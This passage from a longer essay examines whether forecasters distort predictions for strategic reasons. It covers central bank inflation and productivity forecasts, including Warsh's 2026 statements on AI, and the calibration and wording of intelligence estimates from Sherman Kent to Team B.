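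This argument is strong against a secret second forecast, but weaker against distortion that nobody has to hide. For example, the Bank of England may have kept its assumption that long-run inflation expectations stay at 2% partly because it was convenient, without anyone involved feeling that they were lying. That would still count as distortion if the same forecasters, caring only about accuracy, would have dropped the assumption.

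Central banks have also sometimes published forecasts far from their targets. In early 2009 the Bank of England forecast inflation of 0.5% two years later, but actual inflation was 3.6%. At the end of 2022 the ECB's two-year forecast was above 3%. These forecasts suggest that central banks don't always put reassurance first, although the very low 2009 forecast also helped justify the emergency measures of the time.

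### Why the errors look the same either way

A sincere mistake about how quickly inflation returns to target can produce nearly everything that Granziera and colleagues found. Suppose the target is 2% and inflation is 3%. On average, 85% of the gap is still there after each quarter, but the bank believes that only 70% is:

| Quarters ahead | Bank's forecast | Average outcome | Forecast too low by |
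|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00% | 3.00% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.70% | 2.85% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2.24% | 2.52% | 0.28 |
| 8 | 2.06% | 2.27% | 0.21 |

The error is largest at four quarters and then shrinks, because most of the gap has closed by eight quarters. If inflation started at 1%, the errors would be the same size in the other direction. If the bank knew that the true figure was 85% but published the faster return to keep the public calm, its errors would be the same as if it believed its forecast. The ECB's larger bias at intermediate horizons than at very short ones is therefore no reason to favor strategy over sincere belief as the explanation.

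Concern for reputation could also pull forecasts toward the target, even if forecasters have no wish to steer expectations. If the public already expects inflation to match the 2% target, forecasters who want to seem well informed would shift their forecasts toward it.

Researchers can't compare confidential and published forecasts to tell whether a mistaken belief or an incentive causes the bias, because the ECB produces only one set of projections and publishes it right away. Granziera and colleagues would have liked to rerun the ECB's own models with the interest rates, exchange rates and oil prices that later occurred, but they couldn't reproduce the models or the experts' judgement. If such a rerun showed that the models already brought inflation back to the target too fast, a mistaken belief would be the more likely cause. If the bias came from judgement that experts added afterwards,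 and that judgement nearly always moved the forecast toward the target, an incentive would be more likely.

Goodhart and Pradhan report that euro-area inflation stayed below the ECB's two-year forecasts for most of the 2010s. Forecasters who sincerely misjudge policy should learn from such errors. Honest forecasters could still learn slowly, because each forecast takes two years to check and they can always blame the latest error on a new shock.

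Forecasts of other quantities might also help explain the errors. A bank that overestimates how strongly interest rates affect the economy should forecast too large a rise in unemployment after raising them. If the bank's errors were limited to inflation, it would more likely be overestimating public trust in the target, or exaggerating that trust on purpose. The Korean unemployment forecasts can't settle this, because Seong and Lee didn't test them separately for periods of high and low inflation.

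Charemza and Ladley's comparison with other forecasters is probably the best hint of an incentive, since a shock that surprises a central bank should surprise everyone else too. But outsiders may have less faith in the bank's policy than the bank has. A more direct test would be whether the pull toward the target grows when the public starts to doubt the bank. The bank would then benefit most from steering expectations, but would have no obvious reason to become more confident in its own policy.

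### Central bankers in the laboratory

Researchers can't observe a real central banker's intentions, but they can pay people to play the role in an experiment. In *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, Duffy and Heinemann (2021) put students in groups of five, with one as the central banker and four as members of the public. The instructions described water in two containers instead of inflation and unemployment.

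The public earned more for forecasting inflation accurately, and the central banker earned more the closer inflation and unemployment came to low targets. Unemployment fell when inflation was higher than the public had forecast. The central banker therefore wanted the public to expect low inflation, and then had a reason to create more inflation than the public expected.

In one version of the game, the central banker announced a policy but could choose a different one after seeing the public's forecasts. Central bankers tended to announce a low-inflation policy and then choose a more inflationary one. Inflation averaged 69 units, compared with a target of 40. When central bankers had to fix their policy before the public made its forecasts, inflation averaged 45.

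The public partly believed the announcements. Their forecasts rose by about 0.4 units for each unit that the announcement rose, and they underestimated inflation by more than in any other version. The trick became less effective with practice, and central bankers' earnings fell from 91% of what an ideal policy would have given them in the first 15 rounds to 73% in the last 15. When the public could see after each round which policy the central banker had chosen, they gave the announcements about half as much weight.

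The experiment shows that people with a reason to mislead the public will often do so, and that the public takes time to notice. It's weaker evidence about real central banks. The students announced policies, not inflation forecasts, and they profited when inflation was higher than people expected, whereas a bank that exaggerates how soon inflation will return to target usually wants inflation to be as low as it forecast. The students also changed groups after about six rounds on average, but a real central bank faces the same public for decades and has more to lose.

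Distorting a forecast to steer expectations doesn't necessarily harm the economy. Granziera and colleagues cite another laboratory experiment in which a central bank's strategic projections brought inflation back to target faster. That benefit depends on people believing the projections, and they may stop if the errors are repeatedly in the same direction.

### Whether readers correct for it

Readers who know about a pull toward the target can allow for it. Based on the estimates for the ECB, a reader could have added almost 0.4 percentage points to a four-quarter forecast whenever inflation was above 1.8%. That is easier in hindsight, because the estimate uses 25 years of data. But Seong and Lee found that a simple correction based on the Bank of Korea's past errors, which readers could have calculated from published numbers, consistently reduced the typical size of its misses.

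Evidence from the United States, on projections of interest rates rather than inflation, suggests that even professional readers adjust too little. Since 2012 the Federal Reserve has published a chart, the "dot plot", showing where each of its policymakers thinks the interest rate should go. *Anchored to the Dot Plot* (Engstrom, 2026) found that these projections were more accurate than surveys of private forecasters and several market-based measures at many horizons, so private forecasters have good reason to give them some weight.

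The Federal Reserve updates the dot plot only once a quarter, so news can make it out of date between updates. Engstrom found that forecasters then stay too close to the old projection. Suppose the last dot plot showed a rate of 1% and forecasters have since raised their own estimate to 1.5% because of bad inflation data. If they had taken full account of the data, the gap between the two rates would not help predict their later error, but Engstrom's results show that such gaps do. Market prices follow the same pattern, but more weakly.

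The Federal Reserve's December 2021 dot plot showed interest rates rising gradually. By early 2022, inflation data and the Federal Reserve's own statements pointed to much faster increases, but surveys and market rates moved away from the December projections only slowly.

Engstrom's finding isn't direct evidence that readers fail to correct for distortion, since outdated projections can be honest. Private forecasters may also be slow to change their minds whatever the Federal Reserve publishes. Still, readers who give too much weight to a visibly outdated projection seem unlikely to correct for a bias of a few tenths of a point that researchers needed decades of data to find.

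According to Goodhart and Pradhan, financial markets and professional forecasters pay close attention to central banks, while households and firms rely more on their own experience of prices, especially for things they buy often, such as food. But households and firms bargain over wages and set most prices. A central bank that distorted its forecast to hold down wages might therefore mislead bond traders and have little effect on the people it was trying to reach.

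## Central banks on productivity and AI

A central bank's inflation forecast depends partly on how fast it expects productivity, or output per hour of work, to grow. In 1998 hourly pay at American non-financial corporations rose by 4%, which might have pushed up prices. But productivity rose by 3.8%, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose by only 0.2%. An official who expects a new technology to raise productivity can therefore argue for lower interest rates without seeming careless about inflation. It can take years to find out whether the official was right, so incentives can influence a productivity forecast more than a two-year inflation forecast.

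### Greenspan and computers

Alan Greenspan made this argument about computers in the 1990s and turned out to be largely right. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) traces the dispute through the transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates.

In August 1992 the Federal Reserve's staff estimated trend productivity growth at 1% a year. Greenspan asked whether it might be higher. In December he suggested that it might be because businesses, which had spent heavily on computers for years with little result, were starting to get the software they needed to make full use of them. Much of his evidence came from conversations with business leaders.

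The official data seemed to contradict Greenspan's view that productivity was growing quickly. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), the first figures showed it growing by only 0.4% over the year to the third quarter of 1996. Unemployment was falling by the second half of that year, and a sizeable minority of the committee wanted to raise rates, but Greenspan persuaded the committee to leave the interest rate at 5.25%. Revised data later put that year's productivity growth at 2.5%, and core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, kept falling gradually through 1997.

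The table compares the staff's estimates with official figures, which come from The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) for 1989–95 and from Plosser (1999) for 1996–99.

| Estimate or measurement | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Staff estimate of the trend, August 1992 | 1% |
| Growth in 1989–95, as measured in September 1996 | 0.89% |
| Growth in 1989–95, as measured in June 2026 | 1.51% |
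| Staff estimate of the trend, May 1998 | 1.5% |
| Growth from 1996 to mid-1999, as measured in 1999 | 2.05% |

If these averages are a fair guide to the trend, the staff's figures were about half a percentage point too low both times. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*, an earlier study by the same researchers (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010), found that the staff's productivity forecasts were too low more often than too high, and by larger amounts.

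The staff's mistake looks mostly honest. In the 1980s, committee members had also predicted that electronics would lift productivity, while the staff kept their estimate of trend growth at about 1.25%. Growth over that decade was 1.4%, and in 1992 the staff cited the episode as a reason for caution. Private forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's survey were even slower to adjust, keeping their estimate at 1.5% until 2000, then raising it to about 2.5%. The staff also disagreed with their own chairman for years, so they were probably not trying to please him.

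Fear of inflation may still have helped keep the staff's productivity estimate low. A low productivity estimate raises the inflation forecast, and Kliesen found that the staff modestly overpredicted inflation when the committee was raising rates in 1994–95. Capistrán found the same upward bias across 1979 to 1998. The staff finally raised their productivity estimate in May 1998, a change Anderson and Kliesen called "cautiously small".

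Greenspan's own forecast is harder to judge because for years he predicted a direction without giving a competing number. In December 1995 he told the committee that it would probably take five to ten years to know whether he was right. In September 1993, according to a transcript that Anderson and Kliesen quote, he had argued that the official growth figures had to be too low, but conceded that he might appear to be fitting the number to the policy he favoured.

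The American Prospect points out that mismeasured productivity alone didn't justify holding interest rates, although in the popular story Greenspan saw that the economy could grow faster because official statistics understated productivity. Suppose the statistics show output growing by 2.5% and hours worked by 1.5%, which implies productivity growth of 1%. If productivity is really growing by 2%, then output is really growing by 3.5%. The economy can grow a point faster than people thought, but it is already doing so, which leaves no extra room. Greenspan also argued that workers who feared losing their jobs to automation would settle for smaller pay rises.

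The 1990s are also a weaker precedent for cutting rates than people sometimes think. The Federal Reserve raised its rate by a quarter point in March 1997 and did not cut it until late 1998, during a global financial crisis.

By then Greenspan was describing a different effect of productivity, in which higher expected profits raised share prices and households that felt richer spent more. A staff simulation from the period assumed that productivity growth rose by one percentage point in 1999 and stayed there for a decade. Investment and consumption jumped, but supply grew only gradually, so interest rates had to rise to prevent inflation. *Greenspan* (Aversa, 1999) reported that he told a congressional summit in June 1999 that productivity gains couldn't restrain inflation forever, which some analysts took as a sign that rates would rise. Within three years, the same technology had been used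 to argue first for holding rates down and then for raising them, and both arguments were economically defensible.

### Warsh before and after his appointment

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, had applied the first of these arguments to AI. In a newspaper column in November 2025, shortly before he was chosen, he wrote that "AI will be a significant disinflationary force" (quoted in Levin, 2026, *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*), meaning that it would slow the rise in prices. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) explains that the Federal Reserve might then be able to lower interest rates. President Trump, who nominated Warsh, had repeatedly called for lower rates.

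Warsh still sounded optimistic that spring and summer. In *Opening Statement by Kevin Warsh*, Warsh (2026) told the Senate committee considering his nomination that "America's economic growth potential is rising." In July, according to FedScoop, he told Congress that AI was perhaps the most significant change in the economy in his adult lifetime.

By late August, inflation was 3.7%, above the 2% target. At the annual central-banking conference in Jackson Hole, Warsh repeated that the potential for much higher growth was increasing (*In Our Time*, 2026). But he now asked whether AI would cause a sustained rise in productivity and, "if so, when?" He didn't claim that AI would lower prices, and he said the Federal Reserve's main focus should be inflation. The Fed raised rates in September for the first time since 2023.

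In Bangkok in October, Warsh went further and called AI spending a "shock" that was raising demand before it raised supply, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). He still expected AI to make the country more productive and wealthier in the end, but said the path would be "very bumpy". Later that month the committee held its rate at 3.75–4%. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh said productivity growth was strong and inflation was too high.

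On 16 November Warsh presented three staff scenarios for AI's effect on the economy. Rugaber pointed out that Warsh didn't mention inflation, although it had just accelerated and many of his colleagues blamed data centre construction. That construction had sharply raised demand for chips, electricity and copper.

### Does the claim follow the interest rate?

Warsh stressed that AI would lower inflation when that supported lower rates, and that it was increasing demand when the committee had just raised rates. Distortion would produce this pattern, but the data also changed. Rising prices for computers and smartphones give an honest official a reason to want higher rates and to pay more attention to AI's effect on demand.

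The two claims don't contradict each other, since AI could raise prices now and lower them later. Levin calls Warsh's view a long-run bet, but the case for lower rates in 2026 depended on the gains coming soon. A productivity boom in 2032 can't offset inflation in 2027, and if people expect the boom, they may spend more in advance and make inflation worse. Warsh's long-run optimism has changed very little since he became chairman, but he has become vaguer about timing and has acknowledged that the gains could be "quite far out", according to Newsquawk's *Fed Chair Warsh says no cruel choice*.

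The argument for lower rates also leaves out an effect that works the other way. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said in November that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates even if inflation declined, because firms would want to borrow more to invest. The Taylor rule, a common guide to setting rates, shows how the two effects combine. It moves the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, and one for one with the neutral rate, which is the inflation-adjusted rate that keeps the economy in balance. If AI raised the neutral rate by one point and lowered inflation by half a point, then

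change in interest rate = 1 − (1.5 × 0.5) = +0.25 points

Inflation would have to fall by two thirds of a point for the interest rate to stay the same. The numbers are invented, but an official who mentions only the fall in inflation leaves out half of the calculation.

Critics think Warsh still wants to cut rates. In *My Warsh decoder ring*, the blogger ethansharris argues that Warsh no longer argues openly for cuts but still accepts the reasoning behind them. The post cites as evidence the task force on productivity and jobs that Warsh set up. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists its leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic. All three have professional ties to companies that invest in AI or sell it. In their August *Letter to Chair Warsh on the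 Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026), senators asked Warsh to include people who represent workers.

Levin has a different worry, that Warsh has limited his options as chairman by committing himself so heavily to the AI boom. If the boom stalls, Warsh might overreact and give up on further rate rises, even though a slowdown in AI spending could relieve some of the pressure on prices.

Warsh's defenders see him as willing to question old models. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* argues that the Federal Reserve shouldn't hold back growth because older models can't explain the current economy. The 1990s lend that argument some support, because models and data then understated the effect of computers. Warsh told Congress that he wanted outsiders to add to the Fed's own expertise, and people who build or finance AI presumably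 know things that its staff don't. He also said at Jackson Hole that the task forces' recommendations would have no bearing on current decisions.

Warsh also drew attention to AI's effect on demand when doing so strengthened the case for higher rates, which counts in his favour. But he has only one of twelve votes, and by November many of his colleagues were openly signalling support for further increases. He would have lost credibility with them by denying the problem, so his public statements are weak evidence of the rate he would choose alone.

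A numerical forecast with a date would be much more revealing than a phrase such as "a significant disinflationary force", which gives neither a size nor a date. If an official had estimated in November 2025 that AI would add half a percentage point to annual productivity growth by 2030, readers could check a year later whether the estimate had changed. The rise in petrol prices caused by the war with Iran might well have changed the interest rate the official wanted, but it shouldn't have changed that estimate.

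Researchers could also compare officials who see the same data at the same time. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, has said that AI's effect on productivity is unclear but its effect on prices is not. If the officials who most wanted lower rates consistently gave the highest estimates of AI's benefits, that would suggest an incentive was influencing their estimates, though they might also want lower rates because they sincerely expect large benefits.

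These speeches are not Federal Reserve forecasts, and the committee publishes its members' projections separately. The Business Times' *Kevin Warsh kicks off US Fed chief tenure with sweeping review* (2026) reported that the June projections showed inflation slowing sharply in 2027 and interest rates back at their June level by the end of that year. These figures don't show how much help, if any, the members expect from AI.

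### Three scenarios and no probabilities

Warsh said that the scenarios he presented in November were illustrative and were neither forecasts nor predictions, according to Stan (2026), in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*. Staff had generated them with simplified economic models:

| Scenario | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises productivity, and workers and owners of capital share the gains | Above its long-run average | Close to full employment |
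| AI raises productivity but replaces workers | Above its long-run average | Above full-employment levels |
| AI disappoints investors and share prices fall | A slowdown, then a recovery without the productivity gains | Rises |

The first two scenarios have similar growth but very different consequences for workers, so strong growth alone wouldn't show that AI was going well. The scenarios also focus on AI's economic effects, which may matter more to a central bank than how capable AI becomes. The economics blog Money and Banking cites a study by Karger and colleagues in which disagreement about AI's economic effects accounted for about 16% of the variation in forecasts of growth in 2030, while disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for only about a fiftieth as much.

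Nobody can score the scenarios for accuracy, however. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes Warsh as saying that in the first, growth "rises persistently above its long-run average", which doesn't specify by how much or for how long. If growth and unemployment both end up slightly higher, people could disagree about which of the first two scenarios came true. If AI is modestly useful and share prices don't crash, none of the three will have happened, but the staff won't have been wrong, because they didn't predict any of them.

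Suppose the staff had instead defined the scenarios precisely, made sure that exactly one of them had to come true, and given them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A standard way to score such a forecast is to add up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for the scenario that happened and 0 for the others. A lower score is better:

- first scenario happens: 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38
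- second scenario happens: 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.78
- third scenario happens: 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.8² = 0.98

Someone who knew nothing and gave each scenario a probability of one third would score 0.67 whatever happened. Judging the staff's skill would take scores from many sets of scenarios, since one result would prove little. The probabilities would also be useful straight away, because a government planning unemployment insurance would prepare differently for a 30% chance of widespread job losses than for a 3% chance.

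Central banks have good reasons to leave the probabilities out. Their staff may have little idea what the probabilities are, and precise figures could suggest knowledge they don't have. A central bank that announced a 20% chance of a stock-market fall might also help to cause one. At Jackson Hole, Warsh warned of a "hall-of-mirrors problem", in which investors watch the Federal Reserve for guidance while the Federal Reserve watches market prices for information, and both miss what is happening in the economy. He added that promises about future interest rates may have slowed the response to inflation in 2021.

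These reasons would lead an honest institution to publish scenarios without probabilities, but a wish to avoid being proved wrong would lead to the same scenarios. The omission of inflation is a little more suspicious, because Warsh had made his boldest claim about inflation. But he was speaking a few weeks before a rate decision, and he has consistently refused to hint at such decisions.

The staff already estimate probabilities for the economy as a whole, which weakens the excuse of ignorance. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) notes that the staff's confidential briefings have included a chapter on risks since 2010. The December 2018 edition contained both alternative scenarios and a probability distribution for growth. The paper proposes connecting the two by weighting the scenarios to match the distribution.

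A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose growth below 1% has a 5% chance in a boom scenario and a 65% chance in a bust scenario, while the overall distribution gives it a 20% chance. If w is the weight on the bust, then

65w + 5(1 − w) = 20

so w is 0.25, and the bust gets a probability of 25%. The answer is only as good as the overall distribution, which may be a poor guide to AI if it rests mainly on how the economy behaved before.

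Other Federal Reserve officials have used scenarios. Governor Michael Barr presented three in February 2026, and a 2025 chart from the Dallas Fed included both a technological singularity and human extinction. Readers especially need to know how seriously to take each scenario when the possibilities are that extreme. In a speech published by the Philadelphia Fed (2026), Paulson described three scenarios for productivity growth and what each would mean for the long-run interest rate. She then examined whether existing official and private projections reflected such a wide range, which gives readers a way to challenge those projections even without probabilities.

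The Federal Reserve may soon publish fewer forecasts of any kind. In *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, Hoffman (2026) argues that the Fed has forecast badly for some time and that Warsh is probably right to see the dot plot as more trouble than it is worth. In arguing against such guidance, Warsh cites Engstrom's finding that investors and private forecasters cling to old projections for too long, a finding that was possible only because the Fed had published those projections.

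If the problem is how markets would react, the Federal Reserve's staff could still give the committee probabilities in confidence. The Fed releases staff briefings after about five years, which is how researchers learned that the staff had put productivity growth at 1% in 1992. Any probabilities the staff attached to AI scenarios in 2026 could become public in the early 2030s, when readers would know much more about AI's effect on the economy.

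## Caution, vagueness and political pressure in intelligence forecasts

Intelligence analysts may have reasons to sound less sure than they are, and their readers include the politicians who control their agencies' budgets. But they have no equivalent of an inflation target that pulls every forecast toward the same number. Most of their forecasts are secret and contain no numbers, so researchers can rarely score them, and the best evidence comes from Canada.

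### Canadian forecasts that were too cautious

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat between 2005 and 2011. Barnes ran their division, which covered the Middle East and Africa. He had given the analysts a set of phrases with assigned probabilities, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports.

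The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The researchers excluded forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might", which had no numerical probability attached, and forecasts whose outcomes were unclear. Two experts from outside the division judged whether the other forecasts had come true, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 that both checked. After a few smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

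About 94% of these forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, which splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't. By this measure, the Canadian forecasts removed 76% of the uncertainty, while the best experts in Philip Tetlock's well-known study of political forecasting removed about 20%. However, the two groups answered different questions, and Mandel warns in Policy Options against quick explanations of the gap.

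Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. On average, the stated probabilities were 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%. Median underconfidence was 10.6 points for hard forecasts and 4.4 for easy ones. It was also 7.1 points for forecasts that mattered more to policymakers and 4.4 for those that mattered less. People usually become overconfident when questions are hard, so Mandel attributes the pattern to the pressure on analysts to be right about difficult and important matters.

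Some of this caution may have been sincere. Analysts seldom learn how their forecasts turned out, so they may not know how accurate they are. The scale also had no step between 90% and 100%, so an analyst who thought an event was 96% likely had to round. Neither explanation easily accounts for the extra caution on important questions, which is the best sign that incentives influenced the forecasts. But importance and difficulty together explained only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. The analysts also made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, where someone who only wanted to avoid blame would have put most of them.

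Mandel and Barnes then tested a simple correction that makes every forecast more extreme:

adjusted odds = (stated odds)^2.2

The correction changes a forecast of 75% to 92% and a forecast of 60% to 71%. It cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A cruder version used only the steps on the original scale, changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, and cut the gap to 4.6 points.

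These gains probably overstate how much the correction would improve new forecasts, because the researchers chose the exponent using the same data. Turning "almost certain" into "certain" would also be a bold step for an agency to take based on one division's record. And policymakers who had already learned to read the division's forecasts as too cautious would correct them a second time.

A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), converted the probability words in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found good accuracy and underconfidence. The reports' headline judgments were as accurate as the rest, so easy, unimportant forecasts don't explain the good results. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of this research and found the same pattern whether or not analysts had attached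 numbers to their forecasts. Its new analyses reused the earlier data, so they don't independently confirm the findings.

### Overconfident officials

Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias, overconfidence. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners took surveys at military colleges. Each judged 30 to 40 statements, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that participants gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

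Participants were also too ready to believe the statements they were asked to judge. For example, some estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, while others estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%.

Both results can hold because the studies measured different things. Friedman's participants gave quick personal answers on a wide range of subjects. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, and their managers reviewed every forecast. Suppose the evidence justifies 85%, but an overconfident analyst first guesses 95% and a manager worried about blame cuts it to 75%. The resulting report is underconfident. Friedman suggests that organisations may overcorrect their members' intuitions like this. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting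 Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that agencies encourage this by warning analysts about overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence.

Review by managers may not fully explain the underconfidence, because Mandel and Tetlock also cite evidence that intelligence analysts were underconfident in experiments. Friedman describes a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons in American intelligence reports. The early judgments were quite overconfident, but later ones improved. A better test of the effect of review would be to give analysts a quick survey and compare their answers with their finished reports.

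Friedman had some participants spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the other participants (lower is better), almost entirely because they became less certain. The same warning would presumably have made the Canadian forecasts worse, because those were already too cautious.

### What "a serious possibility" means

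In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials behind the estimate, what odds that meant. Kent said he had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then put the same question to the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

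The institute in the running example could exploit that range. Its best estimate is 2035, with a 20% chance of arrival by 2029 and an 80% chance by 2041. It could say there is a "serious possibility" of arrival by any year in between, and at least one of Kent's colleagues would have accepted that use of the phrase.

Kent proposed a short list of phrases with fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%. Colleagues he called "poets" objected that this gave language a bogus precision. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that people broadly agreed on "probable" but disagreed about many other terms. Kent also suspected that analysts, consciously or not, looked for expressions that seemed definite but freed them from responsibility.

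Vague wording can do a lot of damage without any such motive. In early 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put its chances at about 30%, but wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". David Gray, who wrote the report, meant this as a warning, like a grade of C. According to *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), the defence secretary understood it that way, but Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the plan. Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefings. Years later, Gray was still troubled that he hadn't insisted on a number.

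Numerical estimates don't guarantee a useful discussion either. In 2011 President Obama's advisers put the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from 30% or 40% to 95%. Obama later said that the figures had "disguised uncertainty". But unlike Kennedy, he could at least see that his advisers disagreed.

### How much accuracy words lose

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy is lost when forecasters replace numbers with words. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events from a tournament funded by US intelligence and rounded each one to the midpoint of the range covered by the corresponding phrase. For example, "high confidence" covers the top third of the scale, so any forecast in that range became 83%. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score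 after rounding. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of participants in each year.

| Wording | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| "We judge" or "we judge that … not" (two categories) | 31% | 562% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence (three categories) | 12% | 236% |
| Official US word list of 2015 (seven categories) | 0.7% | 6% |

The percentages for superforecasters are huge partly because their errors were so small to begin with. If an event happens after a forecast of 95%, the score is 0.0025. Rounding the forecast to 83% raises the score to 0.028, which is eleven times as much but still low. Most forecasters lose very little accuracy by using the official word list.

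However, the method assumes that readers know the exact range each phrase covers. Mandel and Irwin's review found that accuracy drops substantially when readers rely on their own interpretations. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a separate experiment with 1,202 people, found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when they saw numbers, alone or next to the words. The tournament forecasts also looked only 76 days ahead on average, so they can't show how much precision helps in forecasting a technology nine years away.

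### Do vague words protect analysts?

Many people assume that forecasters choose vague words to avoid blame. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* gives the usual argument, that a pundit who says something "may" happen can take credit if it does and deny having predicted it if it doesn't.

Experiments only partly support this. *When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) found that when an "unlikely" event happened, forecasters lost the least credibility if they had given a number. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) confirmed this, but also found that words did better when the unlikely event didn't happen, and that the format made no difference for events the forecaster had called likely. Since unlikely events usually don't happen, words may help an analyst's reputation most of the time but hurt it when an unlikely event happens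 and leads to an inquiry.

In *War and Chance*, Friedman combines experiments with a review of supposed intelligence failures and suggests that vagueness makes analysts easier to criticize. If an analyst writes "we judge" and means 60%, critics can later read it as 95%. If the analyst had written 60%, critics would have to admit that the report gave the other outcome a 40% chance.

Vague words protect analysts from having their forecasts scored. The Canadian follow-up study had to set aside 1,609 of its 3,622 forecasts as uncodable, which it attributed partly to imprecise language. Analysts may also choose vague words because they believe this protects them, whether or not it does. A CIA officer who reviewed Friedman's book under the pen name Charles Heard (2019) writes that analysts might never admit aloud the fear that precise numbers invite blame. Friedman, who spoke with hundreds of practitioners,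 doubts that such self-interest is common outside the highest levels of government and punditry.

### The missile gap

Officials can also press analysts to forecast something they can't know. Kent describes a typical military planner who asks how many long-range missiles China will have in 1970 and, if the analysts say nobody can tell, threatens to ask someone less expert. Kent's office usually gave in and surrounded its figures with warnings. This pressure creates false precision but doesn't favour a high or a low number, unlike politicization, which favours one answer and is hard to prove because honest analysts can reach the same answer.

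After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American politicians warned of a "missile gap". A US estimate of August 1958 put the Soviet force at 100 intercontinental missiles about a year after the first entered service, and 500 a year or two after that. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies had photographs from spy satellites and had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Soviet Union actually had about four.

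The 1958 figures were estimates of how many missiles Soviet industry could build, so they were closer to a conditional forecast than to a prediction of what Soviet leaders would order. Those leaders chose to build very few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for better ones. American analysts had little evidence of that choice, because spy planes had photographed only part of the country and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting about mass production.

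The US Air Force also had an incentive to estimate high, because it wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, and its estimates were higher than those of the Army and Navy. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. But the official estimate fell sharply during his first year as president, even though the drop embarrassed him. This suggests that it had stayed high more because evidence was missing than because of political pressure.

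### Team B

In 1976 the director of central intelligence, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts challenge the official estimates of Soviet military power. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, was led by the historian Richard Pipes and studied Soviet aims. The panel stated in its report that its members had been chosen because they took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

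A panel like this can distort a forecast even if every member gives their honest best estimate. A ministry that wanted a forecast that a new technology would arrive early could get one by appointing only experts who already expected it by 2030.

Team B's technical forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. It also found no evidence that the Soviet Union could detect submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that such a system might be in use anyway. No observation could disprove that suggestion if a lack of evidence was itself treated as a sign that the system existed.

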